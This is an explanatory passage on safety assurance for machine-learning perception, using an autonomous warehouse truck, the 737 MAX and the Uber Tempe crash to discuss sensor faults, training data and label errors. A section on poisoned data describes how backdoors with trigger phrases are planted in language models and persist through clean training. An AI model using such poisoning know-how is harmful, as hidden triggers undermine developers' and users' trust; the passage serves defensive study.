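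Moving the second camera won't help much when the sun is in front of the truck. A sensor that works on a different physical principle is more likely to help, and the β checklist includes a question about whether the sensors differ in this way. But strong sunlight can also disturb some laser scanners, and dust can settle on any window, so the engineers have to check which conditions on their list would affect both sensors in each pair.

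### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two aircraft accidents show what can happen when software acts on a false sensor reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The software, called MCAS, was a conventional flight control function that did not use AI. It pushes the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too high.

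The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes in its review of the redesigned aircraft how one false reading could lead to repeated commands. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. If a pilot countered it with the electric trim switch and then let go, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. This could repeat for as long as the sensor reported a high angle.

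On the Lion Air aircraft, the false reading came from a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Such a sensor can pass the self-tests described above because it delivers fresh readings on time, all wrong by a constant amount. Only a comparison with another sensor would expose the error, and the aircraft had the data to make one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, found that the flight recorder had logged a difference of about 21 degrees between the left and right sensors during the take-off roll, but the cockpit displays did not show it. Boeing had intended a warning message for such disagreements to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen.

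The missing message also affected maintenance. The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. They reported the speed and altitude warnings they had seen. The engineer followed the troubleshooting procedure for the altitude warning. Neither that procedure nor the one for the speed warning included a check of the sensor's values. KNKT concluded that if the message had appeared, it would have led to a procedure that included this check.

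Boeing's corrected software compares the readings from both sensors and keeps MCAS from activating if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The FAA explains that two working sensors never agree exactly, because of mechanical tolerances and because air flows differently past the two sides of the fuselage during manoeuvres. The threshold therefore has to be large enough to allow for these differences and small enough to catch a false reading.

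Other changes limit the damage if a false reading gets past the comparison. MCAS now activates only once per high-angle event, and its commands are limited so that the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The IET similarly recommends that AI systems have a mechanism that keeps the output within a safe boundary, whatever the algorithm computes.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2021) includes the crashes in its catalogue of accidents in which data was potentially a causal factor. "Potentially" is justified because the House committee blamed a combination of faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency in its management and weak oversight by the FAA. A better sensor might have saved flight 610, but the design would still have endangered every other aircraft of its type.

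### Measuring how a model responds to faults

Nobody can work out from a model's parameters how it will respond to images from a tilted camera, whereas an engineer could have worked out from the MCAS specification what a reading 21 degrees too high would do. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) surveyed research and regulation in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* and judged it still unclear how poor data quality, shifts in the data and redundant models affect safety.

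Developers therefore have to measure the effect on their own model. They take labelled images, add one fault at a time, such as blur, noise or a tilt, and count the people the model misses at each level of severity. If the model uses two types of sensor, they can also shift one set of readings relative to the other, or delete one set entirely. A model that combines a camera with a laser scanner may depend so heavily on one that it fails when that sensor drops out, even though the other would have been sufficient.

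As with the dark coats, the danger also depends on how often the fault occurs. At 10 encounters an hour, each condition contributes

10 × (share of encounters in this condition) × (share of people missed in it).

Some invented figures show how the two interact.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Share of people missed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun in the lens | 1 in 5,000 | All | 2 × 10⁻³ |
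| Dust on the lens | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Camera tilted by three degrees | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

With dust, missed detections in the warehouse are 200 times the truck's limit, even though the model still detects 99% of people, which would look reassuring in a laboratory report. An average score across many kinds of corruption is even less informative, because it gives every fault the same weight regardless of how often it occurs on site.

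Artificial faults are also only approximations. Grey specks that a program adds to an image may not resemble the film of grease and cardboard dust on a real lens. Ullrich and colleagues make the same point about simulation in general and call for a gradual return to the real world. For the truck, this could be as simple as dirtying a lens and driving past a dummy.

### Range, plausibility and cross-checks

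Since some bad images will get through, the truck needs checks that run while it drives. The simplest is a range check, which tests whether a value is possible or acceptable. For the loading door, a few lines of code could count the pixels at 255 and reject the image if they exceed, say, a fifth of the total. This would catch most of the glare, and the engineers can read the rule and test it like any other software. The check would miss a small reflection that covers only the person.

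A plausibility check compares a reading with other information in the system. If the wheels are turning, successive images should differ, so an unchanging image suggests a frozen camera. Nobody can move five metres in the tenth of a second between two images, so a detection that jumps this far is probably false. These checks can be wrong. For instance, when the truck drives towards a blank white wall, successive images may look the same even though the camera is working.

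Cross-checks compare two sensors, as on the corrected 737. When two readings of the same quantity disagree, one is wrong, but the system cannot determine which, so it has to stop relying on both unless a third reading can resolve the disagreement. Comparing different types of sensor is harder because they measure different things. If the manufacturer added a laser scanner to the truck, the model might detect a person at five metres where the scanner found nothing. Those results would contradict each other, and the "person" might be a poster. But if the scanner found an object and the model detected no person, there would be no contradiction, because the object could be a pallet. The same would happen when the model missed the visitor in the dark coat, so a cross-check for contradictions would not catch the truck's most dangerous fault. The scanner would protect the visitor only if the truck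 stopped for every object, including pallets.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

None of these checks can find the dark coat, because the image has no flaws and is only unlike those used in training. An out-of-distribution detector is a program that tries to recognise such inputs. Ullrich and colleagues describe it as a way to check, during operation, the assumptions implicit in the training data.

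The detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. One simple score is the model's confidence. For the dark coat, the model gave "person" 0.2 and therefore "no person" 0.8, so a detector that rejects images with confidence below 0.7 would accept this one. This weakness is common because models can be confident about inputs unlike any they were trained on. Another score is the distance between the list of numbers that the model computes internally for the image and the lists it computes for the training images. The detector rejects the image if this distance exceeds the threshold.

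Either way, a threshold that misses fewer unfamiliar inputs also raises more false alarms. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. This is convenient for comparing detectors but useless as a setting for the truck, whose camera takes 36,000 images an hour. Rejecting 5% of familiar images would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. To raise no more than one false alarm a day, the detector could reject only about one in 864,000 familiar images.

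The truck could wait for five rejections in a row, but successive images are nearly identical, so an odd-looking rack is likely to trigger all five. False alarms would therefore occur more often than the once in about 90 hours expected if the errors were independent. Waiting also takes half a second, during which the truck travels a metre.

The requirement on misses is just as demanding. The truck meets somebody in a dark coat 10⁻³ times per hour, and its limit is 10⁻⁶ per hour. To meet this limit by itself, the detector must spot the person in at least 999 of every 1,000 such encounters. A detection rate of 90% would leave the truck at 100 times its limit.

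A reported miss rate also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. A photograph of a beach is easy to tell from one of a warehouse aisle, but a person in a dark coat in the usual aisle is much harder to flag as unfamiliar, because almost everything in the image is familiar. If the image has two million pixels and the person covers 10,000 of them, the other 99.5% shows the ordinary warehouse, and a score for the whole image may barely change. Testers should therefore use conditions that could realistically occur on site.

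A more basic limitation is that the detector flags unfamiliar inputs, whereas safety depends on catching the inputs that the model handles wrongly. If the operator paints the floor green, every image becomes unfamiliar, but the model may still detect people, and stopping for each image would then protect nobody. Conversely, the model might miss some people crouching behind racks even if the training set contains hundreds of examples. The detector is unlikely to reject these images, because they are familiar. An assurance case that claims credit for a detector therefore needs evidence of how often the detector rejects images that the model gets wrong.

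### Manipulated inputs

Bad inputs can also be deliberate. An attacker can alter the scene in front of the sensor or tamper with the data on its way to the model. The IET's example of an altered scene is a road sign with stickers on it, which a model may misclassify although a human driver would still read it correctly.

Failure rates are of little use against an attacker, who can choose the moment when an attack does most harm and will repeat whatever works. A second copy of the model does not help either. Conventional security measures address tampering between the camera and the computer, such as restricting access to the truck and having the computer verify that each image comes from its own camera. An altered scene is harder to deal with. Adding a different type of sensor makes the attacker's task more difficult, and a rule that the truck stops for any object makes the model's classification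 of that object largely irrelevant.

### When the truck rejects an input

When the corrected 737 software rejects a reading, it displays an alert that requires no action from the crew, because the aircraft can continue and land safely without MCAS. The truck can't continue safely if it can't detect people, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop.

If a single image is bad, the truck need not stop at once. It could rely on the previous image for another tenth of a second, in which it travels 20 centimetres. If the next few are also bad, it could slow down. With brakes that decelerate at one metre per second squared, it needs two metres to stop from its normal speed but only 12.5 centimetres from half a metre per second. If no usable image arrives within a second or two, it should stop and call somebody. The engineers must include the time spent in each stage when they calculate the stopping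 distance, because the truck is partly or wholly blind throughout.

Needless stops waste working time. A detector that rejects only one familiar image in 10,000 still produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one stops the truck and an employee needs two minutes to walk over, look around and restart it, the truck stands idle for 12% of the time. A fleet of 100 trucks would have 360 interruptions an hour.

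Unnecessary emergency stops can also make the warehouse less safe. A truck that brakes suddenly may shed its load or block an emergency exit, and the truck behind it has to brake too. The IET asks engineers to consider whether an AI component will increase the demands on conventional safety systems, and frequent emergency braking does increase them. An employee who has restarted trucks thirty times in a shift without finding anybody in the way may stop looking, and a manager under pressure may ask the technician to loosen the threshold. This is a good reason to keep the threshold under the same control as any other safety setting.

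Sometimes it is better to remove the cause. Ullrich and colleagues note that when observations contradict a system's assumptions, its developers can change the method or narrow the scope until the assumptions hold again. For example, the operator could keep the trucks away from the loading door on sunny evenings or hang a blind there.

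## Choosing and checking training data

A blind at the loading door keeps the sun out of the camera, but the truck's model misses the visitor in the dark coat even in good light. To fix that, the developers need different training images, which they choose by starting with the hazard.

### From the hazard to the data

The hazard is a truck moving towards a person whom it has not detected. At two metres per second, the truck needs two metres and two seconds to brake. It travels another metre if the camera, computer and brakes take half a second to respond. In those 2.5 seconds, somebody walking towards the truck at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.75 metres. The model must therefore detect a person at a distance of

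1 + 2 + 3.75 = 6.75 metres,

or seven metres with a small margin. Nothing in this requirement refers to images or neural networks, and it would be the same for a laser scanner. The engineers then bring in the operating domain. The camera sits half a metre above the floor, the aisles range from sunlit to nearly dark, and people kneel, carry boxes and ignore the rule about vests. The resulting data requirement is that the training set shall contain people at every distance up to at least seven metres, in every listed light, posture and kind of clothing, seen from the height of the truck's camera.

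Now suppose the developers work backwards from 100,000 images they already own, in which everybody wears an orange vest and nobody stands more than six metres away. They write a requirement that the model shall detect people in high-visibility vests at up to six metres. The data fully meets this requirement, and the model would probably pass a test on similar images. But the truck would start braking too late for someone walking towards it, and the specification no longer covers visitors without vests. This is why the IET warns engineers against working backwards.

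Working forwards, the engineers find that the seventh metre is missing from their images and must address the gap. Instead of collecting more images, they could limit the truck to 1.5 metres per second. It would then need to detect people at only 4.9 metres, which the existing images cover. Scarce data can be a good reason to restrict what a system does, as long as the restriction is explicit.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, recommends combining several established techniques for tracing a hazard to the data. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works back to possible causes, such as a lack of pedestrian examples. Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from a fault in one step of data preparation to its effect on the vehicle. A hazard and operability study, like the one described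 earlier for the truck, uses guidewords to find deviations that nobody has listed yet.

The paper's sample requirements also show how easily a data requirement can lose its link to the hazard. One requires at least 10,000 fully annotated images, and its test cases pass a set of 11,000 and fail a set of 9,000, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty road would also pass. Another limits the pedestrian samples to people who are at most 70% hidden. That is reasonable if nobody more hidden than this can be in danger, but not if such a person is about to step out from behind a van. Abbaspour and colleagues do have reviewers trace each data requirement to a requirement on the AI system, and a good reviewer would raise both problems at that step.

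### Data management in AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give a fuller procedure in the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the assurance case. The third stage, data management, has four activities.

The developers first write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and a report justifying them. For a model that reads X-rays in British hospitals, a relevance requirement might list the types of machine used there. Otherwise the model could learn from image artefacts that only other machines produce.

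They then generate the data by collecting samples, preprocessing them and, where real samples are too scarce, adding artificial ones. They split the data into three separate sets: development data, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data that the developers never see. They record each decision in a log. For example, if the vehicle that gathered the video differs from the one on sale, they have to explain in the log why the video is still valid.

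The developers then validate the sets by comparing them with the requirements. AMLAS gives the example of a system for 43 road signs that must work at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal that the data contains no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers cannot fill every gap for most practical systems, and require them to explain why the remaining gaps don't matter.

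Finally, the developers assemble an argument that the data requirements are sufficient and that the data satisfies them. Separating these claims is useful because data can satisfy incomplete requirements. The truck's orange-vest images might satisfy every written requirement about light, distance and posture, but the argument would still fail because nobody wrote a requirement about clothing.

The weak point is the developer's explanation of gaps in the data. AMLAS gives the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which nobody can stage for a camera. That explanation is easy to accept, but a developer could also write that dark coats are rare, which is true even though they put the truck at a thousand times its limit. An explanation that relies on rarity therefore needs a figure for how often the condition occurs.

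### The traffic-sign example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from BSI, applies a specification for AI safety in road vehicles to a model that detects traffic signs.

The engineers start with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They use this number, the frame rate and the braking distance to derive the requirement that the model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The model must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The engineers limit false detections too, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

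The engineers then turn these requirements into a single target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct, and how closely the predicted box overlaps the labelled one. The model must meet the target throughout the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

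Some of the original meaning can be lost when a requirement is turned into measures. A model that misses one frame in 20 of every sign meets the 95% requirement. If all signs appear in the same number of frames, a model that detects 19 out of 20 signs perfectly and never detects the twentieth also meets it. The car can tolerate scattered misses because the next frame corrects them, but it won't respond to a sign that the model never detects. The combined score also allows well-fitting boxes to make up for missed signs. Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold of 0.90 and understand how the measures combine.

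The data consists of about 52,000 images from German roads, but the car is meant for Britain, so the images are not relevant as they stand. BSI's example shows how developers might try to repair such a set.

| Data requirement | What the developers did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the two cameras respond alike to glare and darkness |
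| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed images with irrelevant signs | Where signs that only Britain uses will come from |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | Trained the labelling staff and checked random samples | How many errors the samples missed |
| Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs | Whether any merged signs call for different driving |
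| Every viable combination of conditions | Added artificial rain, fog and glare | Whether the artificial weather resembles real weather |

The last requirement is much harder to meet than it looks. The listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If each of the 43 signs must appear in all of them, the set needs 74,304 images. The developers hold back 20% of their images for internal testing, which leaves about 41,600. Even if every remaining image showed a different combination of sign and conditions, the developers would have to rule out the other 44% of combinations as not viable or cover them with artificial images.

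### How training data produces systematic failures

The simplest fault is a condition missing from the training data. The IET gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cars only from side views and will probably fail on a car seen from the front. It may still be right about a front view, but only by luck. A truck's model trained on people up to seven metres away may well detect someone at eight, but nobody can rely on it to do so without a test.

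A model can fail on rare cases even when its training data includes them, because common cases far outnumber them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, trained on data that came 93.6% from men. They warn that it could perform much worse for groups with little data. An average can hide this gap. For example, a diagnostic model that is right for 95% of men and 70% of women would score 93.4% on data that is 93.6% male, but only 82.5% in a hospital where half the patients are women.

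This follows from the mathematics of training. A model has to give the same score to images it cannot tell apart, and with the usual error measures the best score is the share of those images that show a person. Suppose 310 of the truck's training images contain a dark shape beside a rack in dim light. The shape is a hanging tarpaulin in 300 of them and a person in a dark coat in the other 10. If the model cannot distinguish the two, the score with the lowest average error is 10 ÷ 310 ≈ 0.03, far below the detection threshold of 0.5. The truck therefore does not stop for a person in a dark coat, even though the training set includes such people and every label is correct.

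Cleaning the data can remove important samples. The IET warns that developers may discard anomalous data to keep a model simple, and so remove obscure but genuine cases. It gives no figures for the effect. In the truck's data, for example, a script might delete every "person" box that is wider than it is tall, on the assumption that somebody drew it wrongly, because a standing person is taller than they are wide. This would remove many mistakes, but also the correct boxes around people lying on the floor, who are the least able to get out of the way.

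Filling in missing values can do similar damage. AMLAS describes a medical data set in which many patients have no blood pressure reading, so the developers estimate it from age. A straight-line estimate gives every patient of the same age the same value, which makes a patient with dangerously unusual blood pressure look average. A simple precaution against both problems is to count the samples in each listed condition before and after every cleaning step. If the count for "lying down" falls from 40 to zero, somebody should check the 40 removed images.

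A shortcut is a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, such as the orange vest. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on pictures where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

Shortcuts are hard to notice because they work well on the training data. For example, a training set might contain 50,000 truck images with a person, of whom 49,500 wear an orange vest, and 50,000 images without one, of which 100 show a vest on a hook. The rule "orange means person" is right in (49,500 + 49,900) ÷ 100,000 = 99.4% of cases, so learning what a human body looks like would barely improve the model's accuracy. If the developers add 10,000 images of people without vests and 10,000 of vests without people, the same rule is right in only 82.8% of cases, and the model needs a better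 rule to reach high accuracy. The developers can then check whether the model still relies on the vest by editing it out of some test images and counting how many detections disappear.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system never recognised her as a pedestrian, but the timeline compiled by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, points mainly to the system's design rather than its training data.

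The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. A model might well behave like this if its training data contained few people pushing bicycles, although unstable classifications can have other causes.

The unstable labels were so dangerous because of how the rest of the system used them. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history, so it often predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the system assumed typical behaviour for that kind of object, such as a bicycle following its traffic lane. It assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

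The car was about 50 metres away when the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, with about 22 metres left. It then suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and its design ruled out emergency braking that would make a collision less severe without preventing it. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

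Engineers can separate the two kinds of gap by replaying a recording like this one with one thing changed. If the car still fails to stop when they insert the correct label, the design has a gap that training images cannot fix. If a corrected design stops the car despite the original labels, better training data was not essential. Uber later changed the system so that it keeps the tracking history when a label changes and brakes to reduce the severity of a collision. Neither change depends on new training images. More pictures of people with bicycles might have kept the label stable this time, but another unfamiliar object would have exposed the same design problem.

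The requirements also had a gap. According to the NTSB, the design did not consider pedestrians who cross the road illegally. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of this road, which has no pavement there. A musical event nearby probably raised the number, but a study of the operating domain would surely have found people crossing, since signs prohibiting it were already in place.

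### Collecting, reweighting and altering images

When the data is the problem, the most direct remedy is to collect more of what is missing. AMLAS describes a team that examines its model's errors, finds that many of them involve bright sunlight, and collects more sunlit images. Waiting for the right images would take too long for the truck, which meets somebody in a dark coat once in 1,000 hours. Even a fleet of 100 trucks would need about 14 months to record 1,000 such encounters. Twenty volunteers in dark coats could each walk past a truck 50 times in a day or two, but those 1,000 recordings would show only 20 people, all of whom know that the truck is there. Targeted collection also works only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

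Reweighting makes each rare sample count for more in the average error. If the developers give ten dark-coat images out of 100,000 a weight of 1,000, the ten together account for 9% of the total weight. The model may simply memorise them. In the tarpaulin example, a weight of 30 raises the score to

(30 × 10) ÷ (30 × 10 + 300) = 0.5,

so the truck now stops for the person and also for every tarpaulin. Reweighting has exchanged one error for another, because the model still can't tell the two apart. And if the set contains no dark coats at all, no weight will help, since any multiple of zero is zero.

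Augmentation creates new samples by altering existing ones. In one AMLAS example, a model for chest X-rays must handle images rotated by up to 15 degrees, so the developers rotate each image in steps of one degree and adjust the label to match. Rotating both ways turns one image into 31. This is a good way to teach a model that rotation does not matter, but rotating one image each of ten people in dark coats only gives 310 images of the same people in the same poses. Recolouring vests can make a model rely less on orange with little effort, though the model could still rely on the vests' reflective strips.

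### Simulated data

A simulator can produce scenes that nobody has recorded, including ones too dangerous to stage. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that these gaps don't matter for safety. They add that a simulator may need its own approval process, as some software tools do in aviation.

BSI's traffic-sign example shows how difficult this is even for fog. A simple formula for haze mixes every pixel with grey:

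new pixel = (1 − *h*) × old pixel + *h* × grey.

At *h* = 0, the image is unchanged, and at *h* = 1 it is uniformly grey. In the BSI example, the selected model kept the required precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The example uses haze as a stand-in for fog, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while this simple formula fades everything equally. If developers use the same formula to make the foggy images for both training and verification, a good result shows only that the model works on images made with that formula.

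Simulation tools are becoming more elaborate. Abbaspour and colleagues cite Adver-City, a simulated data set that recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds intense glare and heavy fog. They also describe generative "world models", such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, as important tools by 2026 for simulating possible traffic scenes. Such systems can fill gaps in recorded data much faster than a test fleet can, but the realism of their images is not evidence that a model trained on them will work on real roads.

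Developers can get that evidence by training one model on real images only and another on the same images plus simulated ones, then testing both on real scenes. In an invented trial, the truck's original model misses 120 of 200 real people in dark coats. A second model, also trained on simulated dark coats, misses 10 of the same 200 people and 1 of 200 simulated people. Adding the simulated images therefore cuts the miss rate on real people from 60% to 5%, but a test on simulated people alone would have given a rate of 0.5%, ten times too low. Even at 5%, the truck would fail to stop for somebody in a dark coat 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is fifty times its limit.

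Simulation can also introduce a shortcut. If every image of a person in a dark coat is simulated and every image of an empty aisle is real, the model can learn to recognise the simulator's unnaturally clean edges instead of the person. The developers should simulate empty aisles too.

### Poisoned data

The problems described so far are accidental, but someone can also plant harmful samples in the training data on purpose. A common aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it because the test data does not contain the trigger.

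Large language models are especially exposed to data poisoning because much of their training text comes from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a few poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but the attack still worked.

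Ten images of dark coats have little effect among 300 images of tarpaulins, yet 250 documents can influence a model trained on billions of words. This is probably because the tarpaulin images push the model's score in the opposite direction, while the clean text contains no examples of the trigger followed by normal text.

Training on clean data afterwards does not reliably remove a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues found that it weakened a backdoor only slowly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoors planted in the initial training data survived later training on clean data in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

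These results are for language models, so the figure of 250 does not apply to the truck. But they suggest that a developer cannot dismiss suspicious samples just because they make up a tiny share of the set. It is safer to know where each batch came from, restrict who can change it, and record a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) so that later changes can be detected. A checksum can't reveal that a batch was already poisoned when it arrived.

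### Pre-trained models

Many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained, so they never see most of the data behind it. In the method the IET describes, they copy parts of the existing model, add untrained layers and train the result on their own labelled data. This needs far fewer images than training a model from scratch. The IET also considers that generic models trained and tested on large amounts of data by an open-source community are likely to be less sensitive to variations in training data.

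That may be true on average, but the truck's manufacturer can't infer from it what a particular model has failed to learn. If the developers leave the copied layers unchanged, and those layers turn a dark coat and a dark tarpaulin into the same numbers, the new layers cannot distinguish the two, however good the new images are. In BSI's example, the developers start from a model that had previously worked in an autonomous truck, and argue that the driving scenes are similar enough for both vehicles. This is a reasonable argument about relevance, but it provides no evidence about gaps, shortcuts or poison in the earlier data.

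The integrator can ask the supplier for records of where the data came from, which conditions it covers and how the supplier cleaned it. If the supplier can't or won't answer, the prudent assumption is that the data lacks every condition on the list. The integrator's own tests, with separate results for each condition, are stronger evidence because they measure the finished model. These tests should use new images, since public ones may have been in the supplier's training set. Abbaspour and colleagues mention proposed methods for detecting such contamination from the model's behaviour.

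Comparing the pre-trained model with one trained from scratch on known data also helps. If the pre-trained model does worse in any listed condition, the integrator has a specific fault to investigate. The integrator should keep the exact version that passed the tests and repeat the tests whenever the supplier issues an update.

None of these checks can rule out an unknown trigger. The remaining option is to depend less on the model, and AMLAS allows engineers to set lower requirements for a machine learning component when conventional components provide redundancy. If the truck in this example had a laser scanner that stopped it for any object, a pre-trained model of uncertain origin might be acceptable. Because the truck has only its model, the manufacturer would have to show that a model trained on unknown data misses fewer than one person in ten million.

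## Errors in labels

Labels record what a model should find in the data, such as where people are. The model learns to reproduce these labels in training, and the manufacturer needs them in testing to count the people the model misses. Wrong labels can therefore make a good model look bad in testing or a dangerous one look perfect. They are a failure of accuracy, one of the four properties that Ashmore and colleagues want every data set to have.

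### Where labels come from

Most image labels come from people. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four public data sets with unusual care. Labellers first marked every possible object with a point, in three rounds. Two labellers then worked on the box around each object, and at least 11 chose its class.

Commercial practice can be much messier. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 experts on driving data. One argued that labellers should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Another said the guidelines did not strictly define which pedestrians were "relevant", so labellers interpreted the word differently. Labellers often didn't know what the labels were for. In the warehouse, a labeller who thinks the images are for counting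 staff may well skip a pair of legs behind a rack.

Other models can propose labels for people to check. This is faster, but people tend to accept the proposed label. Penquitt and colleagues measured this effect by asking people for an object's class with and without a suggestion. For kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the suggestion raised the suggested class's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, it had no such effect.

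In medicine, labels often come from text. According to *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, large public collections of chest X-rays rely mainly on programs that extract labels from radiologists' reports. Ambiguous terms and hurried grammar in the reports can cause these programs to extract the wrong labels.

A second sensor can also supply labels. Labellers of driving data often fit three-dimensional boxes to the points that a laser scanner measures. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent error in such boxes. A rotating scanner typically takes 100 milliseconds per turn, during which a car at motorway speed moves three metres. The labellers had apparently fitted boxes to the points without allowing for when the scanner measured each one. In sequences from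 three data sets, some boxes were 2.5 metres out of place, and the error tended to grow with speed. People on foot move much more slowly than cars, so this error matters less in a warehouse.

### The same error in training and test data

Developers often label a whole dataset using one rule and then split it into training and test sets, so any mistake in the rule affects both sets.

*Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* used a chest X-ray data set called CheXpert, for which a program had sorted the findings in each report into positive, negative and uncertain. The study followed established practice and counted "uncertain" as negative in both the training and test sets. If radiologists write "possible pneumonia" when the signs are faint, a model can learn to ignore faint signs and score higher on the test for doing so. Testing on MIMIC-CXR, which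 comes from a different hospital, might not expose the problem, because the same program produced its labels.

Two radiologists have labelled 687 of the MIMIC-CXR reports by hand (*Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*). Comparing their labels with the program's can show where the program misread a report. But they worked from the reports, so a finding that the original radiologist overlooked would still be missing from their labels.

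The truck's developers might tell labellers to mark a person only if at least half the body is visible. The model then learns to classify a mostly hidden person as "no person", and the test counts this answer as correct.

Penquitt and colleagues show how much a score can depend on the labelling rule. They trained the detector RT-DETR-L on KITTI's original labels, and its average precision was 78.5% when tested against those labels but 27.3% against the team's more complete labels. The same change of labels raised the score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because some detections previously counted as false were real but unlabelled objects. The two sets of labels differ partly because KITTI's creators deliberately left some regions of the images unlabelled. A manufacturer still has to check whether anyone in such a region could be in danger.

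### Scattered and consistent errors

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. As with the tarpaulins, the best score for images that a model can't tell apart is the share of them labelled "person". If labellers miss 5% of people at random, the best score for a clearly visible person drops from 1 to 0.95, far above the truck's threshold of 0.5. If they never label half-hidden people, the best score for a half-hidden person is 0. If they miss only 60% of half-hidden people, the best score is 0.4, which is still too low for the truck to stop.

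The overall error rate can be misleading. If one person in 100 is half hidden and labellers skip them all, they miss only 1% of people, compared with 5% when the missed labels are scattered. But the model learns to miss every half-hidden person.

Experiments support the distinction. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks trained on many wrong labels still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most likely one by at least a small margin, even when some wrong classes were more common than others. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for errors that are equally likely to produce any wrong class. With enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes.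 For the truck's two classes, the limit is one half. Labellers who skip every half-hidden person exceed that limit for this group, because all of its labels are wrong, however accurate their other labels are.

*Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) corrected errors in the training labels of the KAIST pedestrian data set, including people whom labellers had marked as background. The detector's average miss rate fell from 11.63% to 7.45%, so wrong labels had caused about a third of its misses.

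### Measured error rates

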